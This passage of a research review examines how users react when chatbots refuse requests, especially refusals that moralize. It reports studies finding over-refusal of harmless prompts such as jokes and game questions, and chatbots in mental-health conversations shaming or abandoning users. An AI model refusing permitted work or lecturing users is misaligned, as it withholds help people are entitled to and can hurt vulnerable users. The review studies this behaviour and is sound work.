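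Participants did, however, rate the human's feedback as more arousing than feedback from either machine, by about half a standard deviation compared with ChatGPT. Brain recordings also showed larger responses to the human's feedback than to ChatGPT's. An early response associated with attention was also larger for AICA-2, the supposedly conscious AI, than for ChatGPT, and the difference was greatest in people who believed most strongly that AICA-2 was the more conscious of the two. With only 40 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in unpleasantness. Participants might also have been rating how negative the feedback was rather than how much it hurt them. On the evidence so far, people recognize a machine's criticism as criticism but react less strongly to it than to a person's.

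A machine's lack of understanding can also make it seem *more* judgmental. In *Judgmental bot conversational agents in online mental health screening*, participants described being judgmental as rushing to judgment without fully understanding the issues. They saw a chatbot as more judgmental because it was less able to understand their problems or make them feel heard. By that definition, a machine that has little insight but sounds confident can easily seem judgmental.

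Purcell and Bonnefon (2022), in *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, found a similar complaint about AI systems that would score people's moral traits from their behavior. In a representative British sample of 446 people, about 40% called this unacceptable and 26% acceptable. People objected more to scoring mental health (49% against 23%) and slightly less to scoring personality traits without moral content (34% against 30%). People found scoring more acceptable the better they expected the scores to be.

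To learn why people expected bad scores, Purcell and Bonnefon gave 495 Americans a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They sorted each person into one of 16 moral profiles, according to whether the person's answers fell above or below the typical level on each of the four. They then showed participants an unlabeled chart of how common the profiles were and asked them to pick out the bar for their own. The true figures came from 131,015 earlier respondents. Most participants, 88%, picked a bar that was too low, and another 496 people made much the same error when they could earn money for a correct guess. (Some of this is arithmetic. More people have common profiles than rare ones, so even random guesses would tend to be too low.)

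In a final study with 506 people, most thought AI would score unusual profiles less accurately than typical ones. The more strongly people believed this, the worse they expected AI to do with their own profile. Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people resist moral scoring because they feel too special for a machine to score accurately.

An employee could react to the assistant in the same way. They may feel that it has no business calling their advertisement deceptive when it knows nothing about the deadline, the manager or the three earlier drafts that were worse. That reaction would be closer to indignation than to shame, but it would still be resentment of a judgment, like the resentment Monin's driver feels toward people with hybrids.

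But other people might also see a moral score. Purcell and Bonnefon mention that one could appear on résumés and dating profiles, and people have good reason to dread a false score that an employer will see, even if they don't care about the software's judgment itself. Moral scoring also has much higher stakes than one remark in a chat window. So the study is better evidence that people fear being misjudged by machines than that they mind a machine's judgment when no one else sees it.

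### The machine or its maker

Someone who feels judged by a chatbot may be reacting to the chatbot itself or to the people who built it. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, concluded that people respond to the computer itself as a source of information. They put all participants through the same interaction with a computer, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people normally have a programmer in mind, mentioning one should change nothing, but the two groups responded differently. A second study that replaced the programmer with a person on a network had a similar result.

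This was in 2000, when programmers wrote most of what a computer displayed. A chatbot's makers don't directly determine its replies, so users should find it even easier to treat the chatbot as the source. Guzman (2019) also found, in interviews with users of voice assistants such as Siri, that some felt they were talking to the phone and others to an assistant inside it, but they weren't thinking of a human at the other end.

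Neither study involved a refusal, which may be what makes people think of the company behind the assistant. Few people wonder who wrote the weather forecast that Siri reads out, but an employee whose assistant refuses to write an advertisement has a reason to ask who decided that. The wording of the refusal may matter too. "I can't help with that under our usage policy" draws attention to a company, whereas "I won't write this because it would mislead buyers" sounds like the assistant's own view.

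The two conditions for reproach apply differently if the employee blames the company. The people who run it have minds and can certainly disapprove of deceptive advertising. They have never heard of this employee, but meat-eaters also resented vegetarians who had never met them. The company is also more like the principled colleague than the assistant is, in that it could have let the assistant comply and may lose customers over the refusal.

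People easily think of selfish reasons for what a company does. Questioning a refuser's motives is one of the defenses Monin describes, and it takes less effort against a corporation than against a colleague who has put their job at risk. An employee who decides that the company behind the machine only wants to avoid a lawsuit can be just as annoyed without feeling judged.

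## How do users react when a chatbot turns them down?

When an AI assistant refuses to write the air purifier advertisement, the employee may be annoyed mostly because the advertisement still isn't written. Looking at how users react when a chatbot refuses for non-moral reasons can help show whether moral refusals also make them feel judged.

### "I'm unable to answer that question"

Nahar and colleagues showed every participant 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each followed by a reply that an AI system appeared to be typing. Some replies were true, and others were false answers the researchers had prepared to sound believable. In four of the five groups, two or four of the replies were refusals. In two of these groups, participants were told only that the system was unable to answer. In the other two, they were also given a reason, either that the system had found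 too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Unexplained refusals scored close to the lowest possible rating. Explanations clearly raised ratings when refusals were rare, but when refusals were frequent, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Even rare, explained refusals scored about a point lower than false answers.

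These very low ratings don't necessarily mean that participants were angry. They were asked how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer, so a rating of 1 may just mean that they got nothing. When asked afterwards whether they found AI refusals frustrating, participants gave an average response only a little above the middle of the scale (3.35). They agreed much more strongly (4.12) that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, so people can evidently approve of refusals as a policy and still dislike receiving one.

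At the end, participants also rated the system as a whole on qualities such as likable, friendly, competent and trustworthy, and said whether they intended to use it in future. The average of these ratings did not differ significantly among the five groups. Participants disliked the refusals but did not seem to hold them against the refuser. In the moral-rebel experiments the refusal cost participants nothing, and it was the refuser they disliked. A fall in liking for the assistant itself would therefore be better evidence of resentment than dissatisfaction with its reply. (Two or four refusals may be too few to change anyone's overall opinion, though, and an average that mixes "likable" with "efficient" could hide a small loss of warmth.)

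People also appear to give a machine little credit for declining to guess, though they may admire a person who declines on principle. Participants rated the refusing systems' answers as no more accurate than those of the system that never refused, even though admitting ignorance on some questions might make someone seem more trustworthy on others. When participants were asked whether refusing is a sign of integrity, their average response was in the middle of the scale.

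Nahar and colleagues tested their expectation that individual refusals would be especially unsatisfying to people with a high need for cognitive closure, psychologists' term for the wish for a definite answer. They measured this trait with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People found refusals less satisfying than answers by a little over 1.9 points, and the gap was almost the same whatever their need for closure. Opinions of the whole system did vary with the trait. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the systems that did, while other people showed no clear preference. Those with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones.

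Disliking unresolved questions can therefore lead a person to think less of a machine that refuses. One of the six statements is about feeling irritated when one person disagrees with what everyone else in a group believes, which is close to how people react to a moral rebel. People who agree with it might dislike both a principled colleague and a principled machine without feeling judged by either, so a study comparing reactions to the two should measure this trait.

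Nahar and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they felt judged. Participants had little reason to feel that way, because they hadn't chosen the questions and nothing in their lives depended on the answers. The experiment also didn't include a human expert who refused to answer, so it can't show whether people would have been any happier to hear "I don't know" from a person.

### Asking for good and bad reasons

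In the advertisement case, the employee has something to feel guilty about. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tried to create that situation by giving 480 participants a motive for each question they put to a chatbot. The questions sounded harmless, but some of the motives were not. Someone who asked about the benefits of a balanced diet might be a nutritionist preparing material for clients or someone writing a misleading advertisement for a fad diet product. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives and turned down those with harmful ones. For the others, the chatbots did the reverse.

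Zheng and colleagues compared four ways a chatbot can turn down a request. A direct refusal gives no reason, an explained refusal gives one, and a redirection declines but offers information on something related. In partial compliance, the chatbot discusses the subject in general terms, leaving out anything specific enough to act on, and never says no. Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales, for a total of 3,840 question-and-reply pairs. The averages below are sums of coefficients from the researchers' statistical model.

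| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

Of the measures Zheng and colleagues used, disturbance comes closest to whether people felt judged. They asked participants to consider feelings of being "personally bothered, hurt, or distressed" by how the chatbot had handled the request. Even a direct refusal scored below the midpoint of 4, so participants were more frustrated than hurt. But people can feel bothered without feeling judged, and the question doesn't separate the two.

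Partial compliance did best of the four on every measure. Both it and redirection offer some general information, but only redirection includes an explicit "no". Redirection scored more than a point higher on frustration and 0.84 points higher on disturbance. The "no" itself may upset people, apart from the loss of the information. But partial compliance also stays closer to the question, so participants may have felt that they got more out of it. People dodge each other's requests in much the same way, and Zheng and colleagues connect the tactic with research on politeness. For example, a colleague who didn't want to argue with the employee might write a bland advertisement about clean air and say nothing more.

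Whether the motive was good or bad explained almost none of the variation in frustration or disturbance in an analysis that also included what participants expected from the chatbot and how far it seemed to comply. Participants cared much more about whether the reply matched their expectations of how much information the chatbot should share. The statistical model accounted for 78% of the variation in satisfaction and 45% of the variation in frustration, but only 13% of the variation in disturbance. Some of the unexplained variation in disturbance is surely noise, but some could come from causes that nobody measured, such as feeling judged.

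### Does a guilty conscience make it worse?

If resentment came from a guilty conscience, the fad-diet advertiser should react worse to a refusal than the nutritionist does. Zheng and colleagues report that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to being refused, but they base this only on the interaction terms in their statistical model. When all the terms that apply to each group are added together, the estimated reaction is slightly less negative for people with harmful motives.

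Direct refusals frustrated people whether their motive was harmful or harmless, and if anything, people minded them more when it was harmless. Compared with people whose harmless request got a full answer, those with a harmful motive were 2.78 points more frustrated by a direct refusal, and those with a harmless motive 3.27 points more. They were also more disturbed, by 1.52 and 1.82 points respectively. Redirections and explained refusals show smaller gaps in the same direction.

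This is weak evidence against the idea that refusals hurt because people feel guilty. The participants were role-playing, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether they stayed in character. Someone who has spent a minute or two imagining writing a misleading advertisement has little to feel guilty about. The chatbot also received only an innocent question about diet, so its refusal may not have felt like a judgment of the participants' hidden motive. And nobody had yet deceived a buyer, whereas the people who disliked the moral rebel had already accused the suspect.

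People can anticipate reproach without guilt, as Minson and Monin's study of meat-eaters showed. A nutritionist who is refused could suspect that the chatbot has taken them for a crook, and mind this more because it's untrue. The advertiser might mind less, having half expected to be caught. To test for reproach, researchers would have to ask both users how they thought the chatbot had judged them, which Zheng and colleagues didn't do.

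They did ask how ethically appropriate each reply was, given the motive. By the same calculation, people with a harmful motive rated a direct refusal about 1.7 points less appropriate than a full answer. This resembles do-gooder derogation, in which people disparage someone whose good conduct makes their own look bad. A simpler explanation is that the answers contained harmless, widely available information, such as the benefits of a balanced diet. The gap was much larger, about three points, among people with harmless motives, which suggests that those with harmful motives did see some justification for the refusal.

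As in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, only machines refused, so the study doesn't show how people would have reacted to a human refusal. A librarian who declined to discuss balanced diets might have caused as much frustration and much more hurt.

### Reasons, diversions and reproaches

Zheng and colleagues adapted three of their strategies from *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), which compared four styles of chatbot denial in two studies. One study covered requests that a language model can't fulfil, and the other covered requests that its makers' policies don't allow. Participants found brief denials without a reason the most frustrating, and rated them less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally liked the "diverting" style. Participants rated the reply rather than what it implied about the person who asked, and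 all four styles came from a language model, so the results are more useful for designing chatbots than for studying resentment.

The other two styles were "factual" and "opinionated". Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, later adapted all three. They had a chatbot turn down 22 creative writers who asked for help that chatbots normally give, such as a story outline. In the factual version, the chatbot explained that an AI lacks a human's ability to do the job. In the diverting version, it suggested three things the writer could do instead. In the opinionated version, it told the writer that asking an AI was inappropriate and described what they were missing by doing so.

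The opinionated version is an open reproach for something many writers consider innocent. Its wording should hardly matter if people minded only losing the help, but the writers' reactions varied with their stage of work, their beliefs about what makes writing good, and the role they wanted the AI to play. A writer who already suspects that using a chatbot is a kind of cheating might take the criticism to heart, while one who sees the chatbot as a fancy thesaurus might find the lecture absurd. While the researchers were designing the refusals, one writer told them in an interview, "If I'm refused, I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable."

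These writers had more at stake than participants in the other experiments, because the requests were typical of their own work. But Qin and colleagues collected opinions in conversation and did not measure how judged the writers felt. They also did not have a human editor give the same refusals for comparison.

### Shame and betrayal

People in distress who turn to a chatbot have far more to lose from a refusal than someone who wants a story outline. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals about refusals in mental health conversations. Thirteen of the users had been refused. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

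Several users felt judged. One woman said she "felt shame" when a chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something or that she had raised something inappropriate. She said many people experience such refusals as "shaming and blaming us". Another user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't been true when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilizing and began to wonder what the chatbot would do with what he had told it.

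The same man had liked talking to a chatbot because he could be honest without worrying about what others would think of him. Customers chose the pharmacy robot for much the same reason. A refusal can take away that advantage because the machine then seems to have an opinion of the user.

A third user, who wanted to discuss ritual uses of a prayer, was told that the chatbot couldn't break curses for her, and found its deflections insulting. By their own accounts, none of the three had asked for anything wrong. Their anger at being misjudged is closer to Williams's anger at the self-checkout than to the discomfort of people who have just accused a Black man and then meet someone who refused to. It also fits the finding that Zheng and colleagues' participants were slightly more frustrated when they were refused despite a harmless motive.

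Other users felt abandoned. One had wanted help during an online conflict and felt "kind of betrayed" by the refusal, despite knowing that "it was just the machine with safety protocols". Another had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend and was indignant that a friend would limit what they could talk about. When it stopped talking to him, he became angry and sad, and felt he was "losing a friend".

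These are clear cases of people taking a machine's refusal personally, and the second man's indignation looks like resentment in Strawson's sense. But he resented disloyalty, and didn't complain that ChatGPT thought itself better than him. Someone can be furious with a friend for letting them down without suspecting the friend of feeling superior.

A professional in the study thought that a person who was already hopeless or depressed would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." She was imagining how a patient might react rather than reporting what one had said. This reaction has no obvious parallel when a human refuses. The chatbot's low status would make the rejection worse, because a chatbot is supposed to help anybody, even though people usually assume that a machine's low status protects them from its opinion.

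Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, also argue that an abrupt refusal can leave users feeling rejected or ashamed, particularly if they have a history of rejection or trauma. Their main example is an anonymous post by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. They suggest, among other changes, that the chatbot tell users the limits are "about how I'm designed, not about you." They offer this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

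The woman who had felt ashamed similarly preferred the wording used by Replika, a companion chatbot, which apologizes and says it is still learning how to talk about a topic. Both versions blame the system rather than the user. If this makes a refusal easier to take, one reason could be that it doesn't imply the user is at fault, though an apology and a friendlier tone might help regardless.

### Disguised refusals

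Interviewees also complained about indirect refusals, in which the chatbot keeps talking but steers the conversation elsewhere without clearly saying no. This resembles partial compliance, the most popular of Zheng and colleagues' four strategies. The woman who found direct refusals shaming still preferred them to indirect ones, which she called "camouflage" that "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you".

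She may have disliked the disguised refusal because she had used chatbots long enough to recognize the stock phrases. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw partial compliance in only one reply and had little reason to suspect that the chatbot was being evasive. She thought soft refusals might well feel gentler to newcomers, so the two findings are compatible, and the advantage of partial compliance may fade as people get used to it.

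Suggesting an alternative can also backfire. Wester and colleagues' participants liked being pointed toward something else, but the man who mentioned his drinking already knew he could see a doctor. The woman who had felt shame has a disability, and a chatbot's suggestion that she take a walk outside distressed her. A suggestion that doesn't fit a person's life can make them feel that the chatbot hasn't listened, which is what people in the mental health screening study meant when they called a chatbot judgmental.

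Some users blamed the company. The user who had asked about prayer said that direct refusals sounded "corporate" and clearly different from the main system, and she compared the hurt to that of "institutional carelessness". She seems to have thought that somebody else had interrupted the chatbot, not that the chatbot had turned against her.

### How long the anger lasts

The interviews show that refusals can cause shame and a sense of betrayal, but not how often they do. Tang and colleagues' volunteers may have come forward because they had something to complain about. In the survey, users and professionals rated example refusals on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both averages are near the midpoint, even though the examples came from news stories and Reddit discussions, where bad experiences are overrepresented.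 Many of the people in the study used chatbots for therapy or companionship, so they could lose a bond that an employee who wants advertising copy doesn't have.

The anger didn't always last. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that "ChatGPT did the right thing" in telling him to seek help. People in the survey also rated the long-term effects of refusals as more positive (4.07) than the immediate ones (3.49), although they were judging examples, not tracking their own feelings over time.

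Tang and colleagues did not include human refusers, but one psychologist compared the chatbots with her own practice. When a client's suicidal intentions require her to involve others, the client often gets upset with her too and feels that she has broken their trust. She thought a therapist can hope to repair the relationship afterwards, but an AI system may not be able to.

On the other hand, a machine may need less forgiveness. The user who felt betrayed during the online conflict eventually concluded that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe". This is a version of Strawson's objective attitude, and it is harder to take toward a colleague, whose refusal can't be explained as a safety feature. This view seems to have ended the user's grievance against the chatbot but not the distress, because the user still felt that nobody could help.

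## Does giving a moral reason make a machine's refusal worse?

Some of the people who felt judged by chatbots had been told that they were raising something inappropriate, but others had been told only that the chatbot couldn't give medical advice. Researchers would have to compare refusals with and without a moral reason to learn whether giving one makes a refusal worse. Politeness theory predicts that it does, because a moral reason criticizes the person who asked.

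### Three ways to turn down the same request

Linguists use "face" to mean the public image that people want to maintain. In Brown and Levinson's 1987 theory, face has two parts. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (Wen and Williams, 2022) summarizes positive face as the wish for a desirable self-image and negative face as the wish to act freely, without imposition. A face threat is damage that an utterance does to either part. An order threatens the hearer's negative face. A refusal can threaten negative face by getting in the way of what somebody wanted, and positive face by implying that they shouldn't have wanted it.

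Suppose the employee asks the AI assistant for the air purifier advertisement and the assistant refuses. It could give any of three reasons.

| Reason | Wording | Where the blame goes |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | "I can't write this, because I have no data on the purifier's health effects." | The assistant, which lacks something it needs |
| Company policy | "I can't write this, because my guidelines rule out unproven health claims." | The company that wrote the guidelines |
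| Ethics | "I won't write this, because it would mislead buyers about their health." | The employee, who asked for something wrong |

All three versions leave the employee without a copy, so they threaten negative face about equally. Only the third openly criticizes what the employee was trying to do. The policy version may rest on the same moral concern, but Li and colleagues classify it separately because it presents the limit as someone else's rule, while the ethical version presents the judgment as the assistant's own.

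The line between "can't" and "won't" is less clear for a machine than for a person. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, point out that a robot's programming may make it unable to act unethically, which makes its willingness hard to separate from its ability. An employee who thinks of the assistant this way could hear "I won't" as "I can't" and not feel criticized.

The audience also matters. Wen and Williams sketch a formula for how socially damaging it is to call out a wrong. For each person present, including the wrongdoer, they multiply the face threat in the words by how much the wrongdoer cares about looking good to that person, then add up the results. They concede that the hundredth observer probably adds less than the third. In a private chat, the employee is the only person present, so the total is small. It would be much larger if a colleague said the same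 words in a team meeting.

Wen and Williams add that bystanders may also feel threatened if they didn't know about the norm, and mention people who have broken it themselves. An employee who has already handed in an advertisement is in that position when somebody else declines to write one. Face theory therefore covers the moral-rebel case as well as the ordinary chatbot refusal. But it is a theory about the effects of utterances, and people can expect reproach from someone who has said nothing to them.

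### Which replies users prefer

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see replies from two language models, and either choose the better reply or call it a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used 49,938 of these comparisons to study how users judge refusals. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was right on 88% of the labeled replies held out from training.

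Pasch distinguished refusals from disclaimers, in which a model mentions a concern but attempts the task anyway. Either kind could be technical or ethical, and Pasch counted legal and safety concerns as ethical.

| Reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
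| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

In head-to-head comparisons between models, ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones overall, and less than a third as often when the other model answered the prompt. The difference in win rate grew to about 16 percentage points after Pasch adjusted for which models were compared, the other model's type of reply, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt.

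If people expect reproach from a machine, a refusal on moral grounds should bother them more than one with no moral content, and these votes fit that prediction. Pasch similarly suggests that an ethical refusal can feel as though the system is evaluating the user's intent. Pasch had also considered that users might trust a model more for being careful, but the votes went the other way.

Still, the votes don't show that users felt judged, or even that they minded the moral reason, because Pasch's ethical category includes refusals that give no reason. One example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. This refusal counts as ethical because of what the user asked. The study therefore compares *requests* that models decline on ethical grounds with those they decline on technical grounds, and some of the penalty may be for curtness.

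Ethical refusals could also lose more often than technical ones simply because the competing answers are better. A typical technical refusal is a reply to a question like the current price of gold. If the other model has no live data either, its answer is probably a guess, and a user who notices may prefer the honest refusal. But when one model refuses to explain how to cheat in a video game and the other explains it, the user gets an answer that works.

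Many users may also have thought the refusal was a mistake. Pasch ran the prompts that drew ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest often involved lighthearted jokes or cheating in games. Someone who asks for a joke and gets a refusal has good reason to vote for the other model, even if they don't feel accused.

A vote also records which reply the user thought was better, not whether they dislike the model that lost. People give very low ratings even to refusals with no moral content. The models are also old, from 2024 or earlier.

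Replies with disclaimers are better evidence of how people react to moral language itself. In Pasch's example, a model says that it does not encourage gambling and then provides the betting formula the user wanted. Replies with ethical disclaimers beat normal answers slightly more often than replies with technical disclaimers did. When users got help either way, a moral remark seems to have hurt a reply's chances no more than a technical one. That would be surprising if people strongly resented any moral comment from a machine. These remarks may have been too mild to offend anyone, though, and the model still complied, unlike a moral rebel.

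### Plainly harmful requests

Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when the moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. They won 15% for requests about illegal activity and 17% for hate speech (only 41 cases), but 5% for sexual or violent content. Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason for it.

Another possible explanation is that both models are more likely to refuse a harmful request, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer. Users declared a tie in 51% of the comparisons involving illegal activity, compared with 38% for unflagged prompts, as one would expect if both models had often refused. Pasch's figures for flagged prompts don't adjust for how the other model responded.

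If Pasch is right, the result is some evidence against the idea that users feel reproached. People who ask for something plainly wrong have the most to be ashamed of, yet they seem to mind refusals least. But some people probably type harmful prompts into a comparison site just to see what the models will do, and they have little to feel guilty about.

### A reason or a lecture

Pasch also found that, among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a 9-point rise in the chance of winning. A similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt went with a 1.6-point rise. Length made no clear difference to technical refusals.

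A longer refusal has room for reasons, so users may prefer a moral reason to none. Reasons without moral content help too. Nahar and colleagues found that people whose system had explained its refusals viewed AI refusals less negatively afterward than people who got no explanation. But length is a crude measure, because users might prefer a long refusal for a useful suggestion it contains, and Pasch's measures can't distinguish a sentence of explanation from a paragraph of moralizing.

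The effect of a moral reason depends on what the machine would say otherwise. Users may like "I won't write this because it would mislead buyers" better than a bare "I can't help with that" but less than "I have no data on this." Nobody can tell from the Arena votes, because no user saw the same request refused in all three ways.

### Fewer apologies, more criticism

Models have changed how they refuse since Pasch's data were collected. Li and colleagues gathered 3,200 replies, of which 77% were refusals. About 70% of those refusals gave an ethical reason, but the share varied widely between models. GPT-4o, one of the older models, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

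OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0–4%. People often soften a refusal by hedging or by explaining before saying "no". None of the 16 models hedged, and only about 3% of refusals put the explanation first. The models made up for this mainly by being useful, offering a different topic or task in 55% of refusals and providing some alternative help in 39%. In politeness theory, even a helpful suggestion is a small imposition because it steers people toward something they didn't ask for.

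Li and colleagues argue that a refusal expressing concern for the user can be as judgmental as open criticism, because it treats the request as a sign that something is wrong with the person. For example, when a prompt asked where to stab somebody to paralyze them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. The researchers are more troubled that about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm called the act or the intention wrong, since people who raise these subjects may already be ashamed.

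Zappavigna found that chatbots apologized and then told users what was "important" and "not appropriate". This puts the user at odds with a value as well as a rule. Li and colleagues found that the early-2026 models they tested had largely stopped apologizing but still made moral evaluations.

Neither study measured how users reacted, but Li and colleagues ask whether safety training has led models to adopt "a stance of moral superiority over users". Meat-eaters suspected vegetarians of feeling superior on very little evidence. A chatbot user has more evidence when the chatbot states a moral reason for refusing, but may read that statement as boilerplate.

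It is also unclear how Arena voters would judge the newer refusals. These include reasons more often than GPT-4o's refusals did, which voters might like, but they also contain criticism of the user and no apology, which people should dislike according to politeness theory.

### How harsh a robot can be

Jackson and colleagues kept the moral objection and varied its tone. They showed 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other either asked the robot for a hint about how to win or asked it to check whether the absent student's wallet had any money in it. The robot either asked pointedly whether the student was sure they should be asking this or gave a rebuke that ended "It's wrong!" Everyone watched all four combinations of request and response.

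The viewers found the rebuke about right for the wallet but much too harsh for the hint. They found the question about right for the hint and, less clearly, too soft for the wallet. Their liking for the robot clearly fell only when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. The rebuke did not change how serious they thought either request was.

Nobody had criticized the viewers, so they had no reason to feel reproached. Their dislike looks more like disapproval of an overreaction, and they might have disliked a person who snapped at the student just as much. Since both replies objected on moral grounds, the experiment can't show whether viewers would have preferred a technical excuse. It does suggest that people can watch a robot condemn something seriously wrong without liking the robot much less, though a student caught asking about the wallet might feel differently.

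### Being corrected by a chatbot

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured how people react when a chatbot corrects their own plans, although the chatbot did not refuse anything. The 158 participants imagined going against advice they had decided to follow, for example by eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, or by flying after resolving to cut their emissions. A direct chatbot told them what not to do and what to do instead. A polite one suggested an alternative. A third seemed to let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself, stumbling over phrases like "perhaps not the most health-conscious choice". Participants rated their reactions on seven-point scales.

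| Style | Anger | Guilt | Threat to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.29 | 2.75 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Apparent slip | 2.39 | 2.53 | 2.83 |

The polite chatbot made people less angry than the direct one and seemed less of a threat to their freedom, but the two did not differ clearly in how guilty they made people feel. The extra anger at the direct chatbot therefore looks like reactance, a dislike of being told what to do, and there is little sign that shame caused it.

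When the direct chatbot corrected choices that mainly affect society, such as taking a flight, people tended to feel angrier but less guilty than when it corrected choices about their own diet, sleep or money. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance, but the pattern also suggests that the anger did not come from guilt. If it had, the two should have risen together.

The apparent slip comes closest in the experiment to anticipated reproach, because it hints at a low opinion that the chatbot is trying to hide. It gave no orders, yet it made people feel guiltier than the polite version did and about as angry as the direct version did. This would be expected if people can feel judged by a machine that does not openly condemn them. But they may also have found the stumbling fake. In one of the questions about freedom, people rated whether the message was trying to manipulate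 them, so a high score there could reflect annoyance at a trick.

All of these averages are well below the middle of the scale, and the participants were role-playing. They could also still order the imaginary burger, which a refusal would have prevented. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people would react worse to the same correction from a person.

Politeness also has drawbacks. Participants described the polite chatbot as boring, although they found it the most persuasive of the three. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work by Mott and colleagues in which people generally preferred robots to refuse inappropriate requests directly and formally. This fits viewers' opinion that Pepper's gentle question about the wallet was too polite. An assistant that responded very gently to the misleading advertisement might irritate the employee less but leave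 them thinking there was little wrong with the advertisement.

### What developers want from a refusal

Some of the rules developers publish for their models' behavior concern preaching. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, reports that OpenAI's models followed the company's rules against judgmental refusals relatively well, but did worse on some others, such as those on political manipulation. For the main scores, a company's own model was the judge, so the scores measure whether the company's models are consistent with its rules, not whether users would find the refusals judgmental.

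One way to avoid judgmental refusals is to refuse less. In February 2025, OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), required "refusal or extra caution" for some categories of request. By October, OpenAI had changed this to "refusal or safe completion". In a safe completion, the model meets the need behind a request as far as it can without giving harmful details. This is much like the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred to other kinds of refusal.

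OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec again in October 2026, reorganizing it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*) reports that the company dropped most of the rules about style. OpenAI cautions against a model "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it but should leave the decision to them. This approach resembles Pasch's ethical disclaimers, which users chose far more often than refusals.

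This passage is about who decides, so it protects negative face more than positive face. A model could follow it fully and leave the employee free to run the advertisement, yet still make them feel they had been caught doing something shabby.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. That emphasis may help explain how often Claude Opus 4.6 gives ethical reasons, though Li and colleagues did not test this. A company that wants its model to have good character has less reason to make it attribute its refusals to a policy. But the employee can blame the company for a policy, and is more likely to take a refusal in the model's own name as the model's judgment.

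## How do onlookers judge a robot that disobeys or holds back on moral grounds?

Onlookers in the moral-rebel experiments tended to like the person who refused, though the evidence for this was weak. If onlookers like a machine that refuses just as much, any hostility towards it from the employee who wrote the air purifier advertisement probably comes from what the employee did. If onlookers dislike the machine, the employee may just object to disobedient software, as they do.

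Most research on robots that make moral choices uses onlookers, who read a story in which they play no part and then say how much they would blame or trust the robot. Their answers show what people think of such machines when their own conduct isn't in question, but can't show whether a machine's refusal threatens anybody's view of themselves as decent.

### A repair robot at the switch

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare moral judgments about humans and robots. Its two online experiments, with 316 people, used a version of the trolley problem, the dilemma of whether to kill one person to save several. In the coal-mine story used in this line of research, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" notices that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Switching the train to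 a side rail would save them but kill a miner working there. The repairman or robot either switches the train or holds back.

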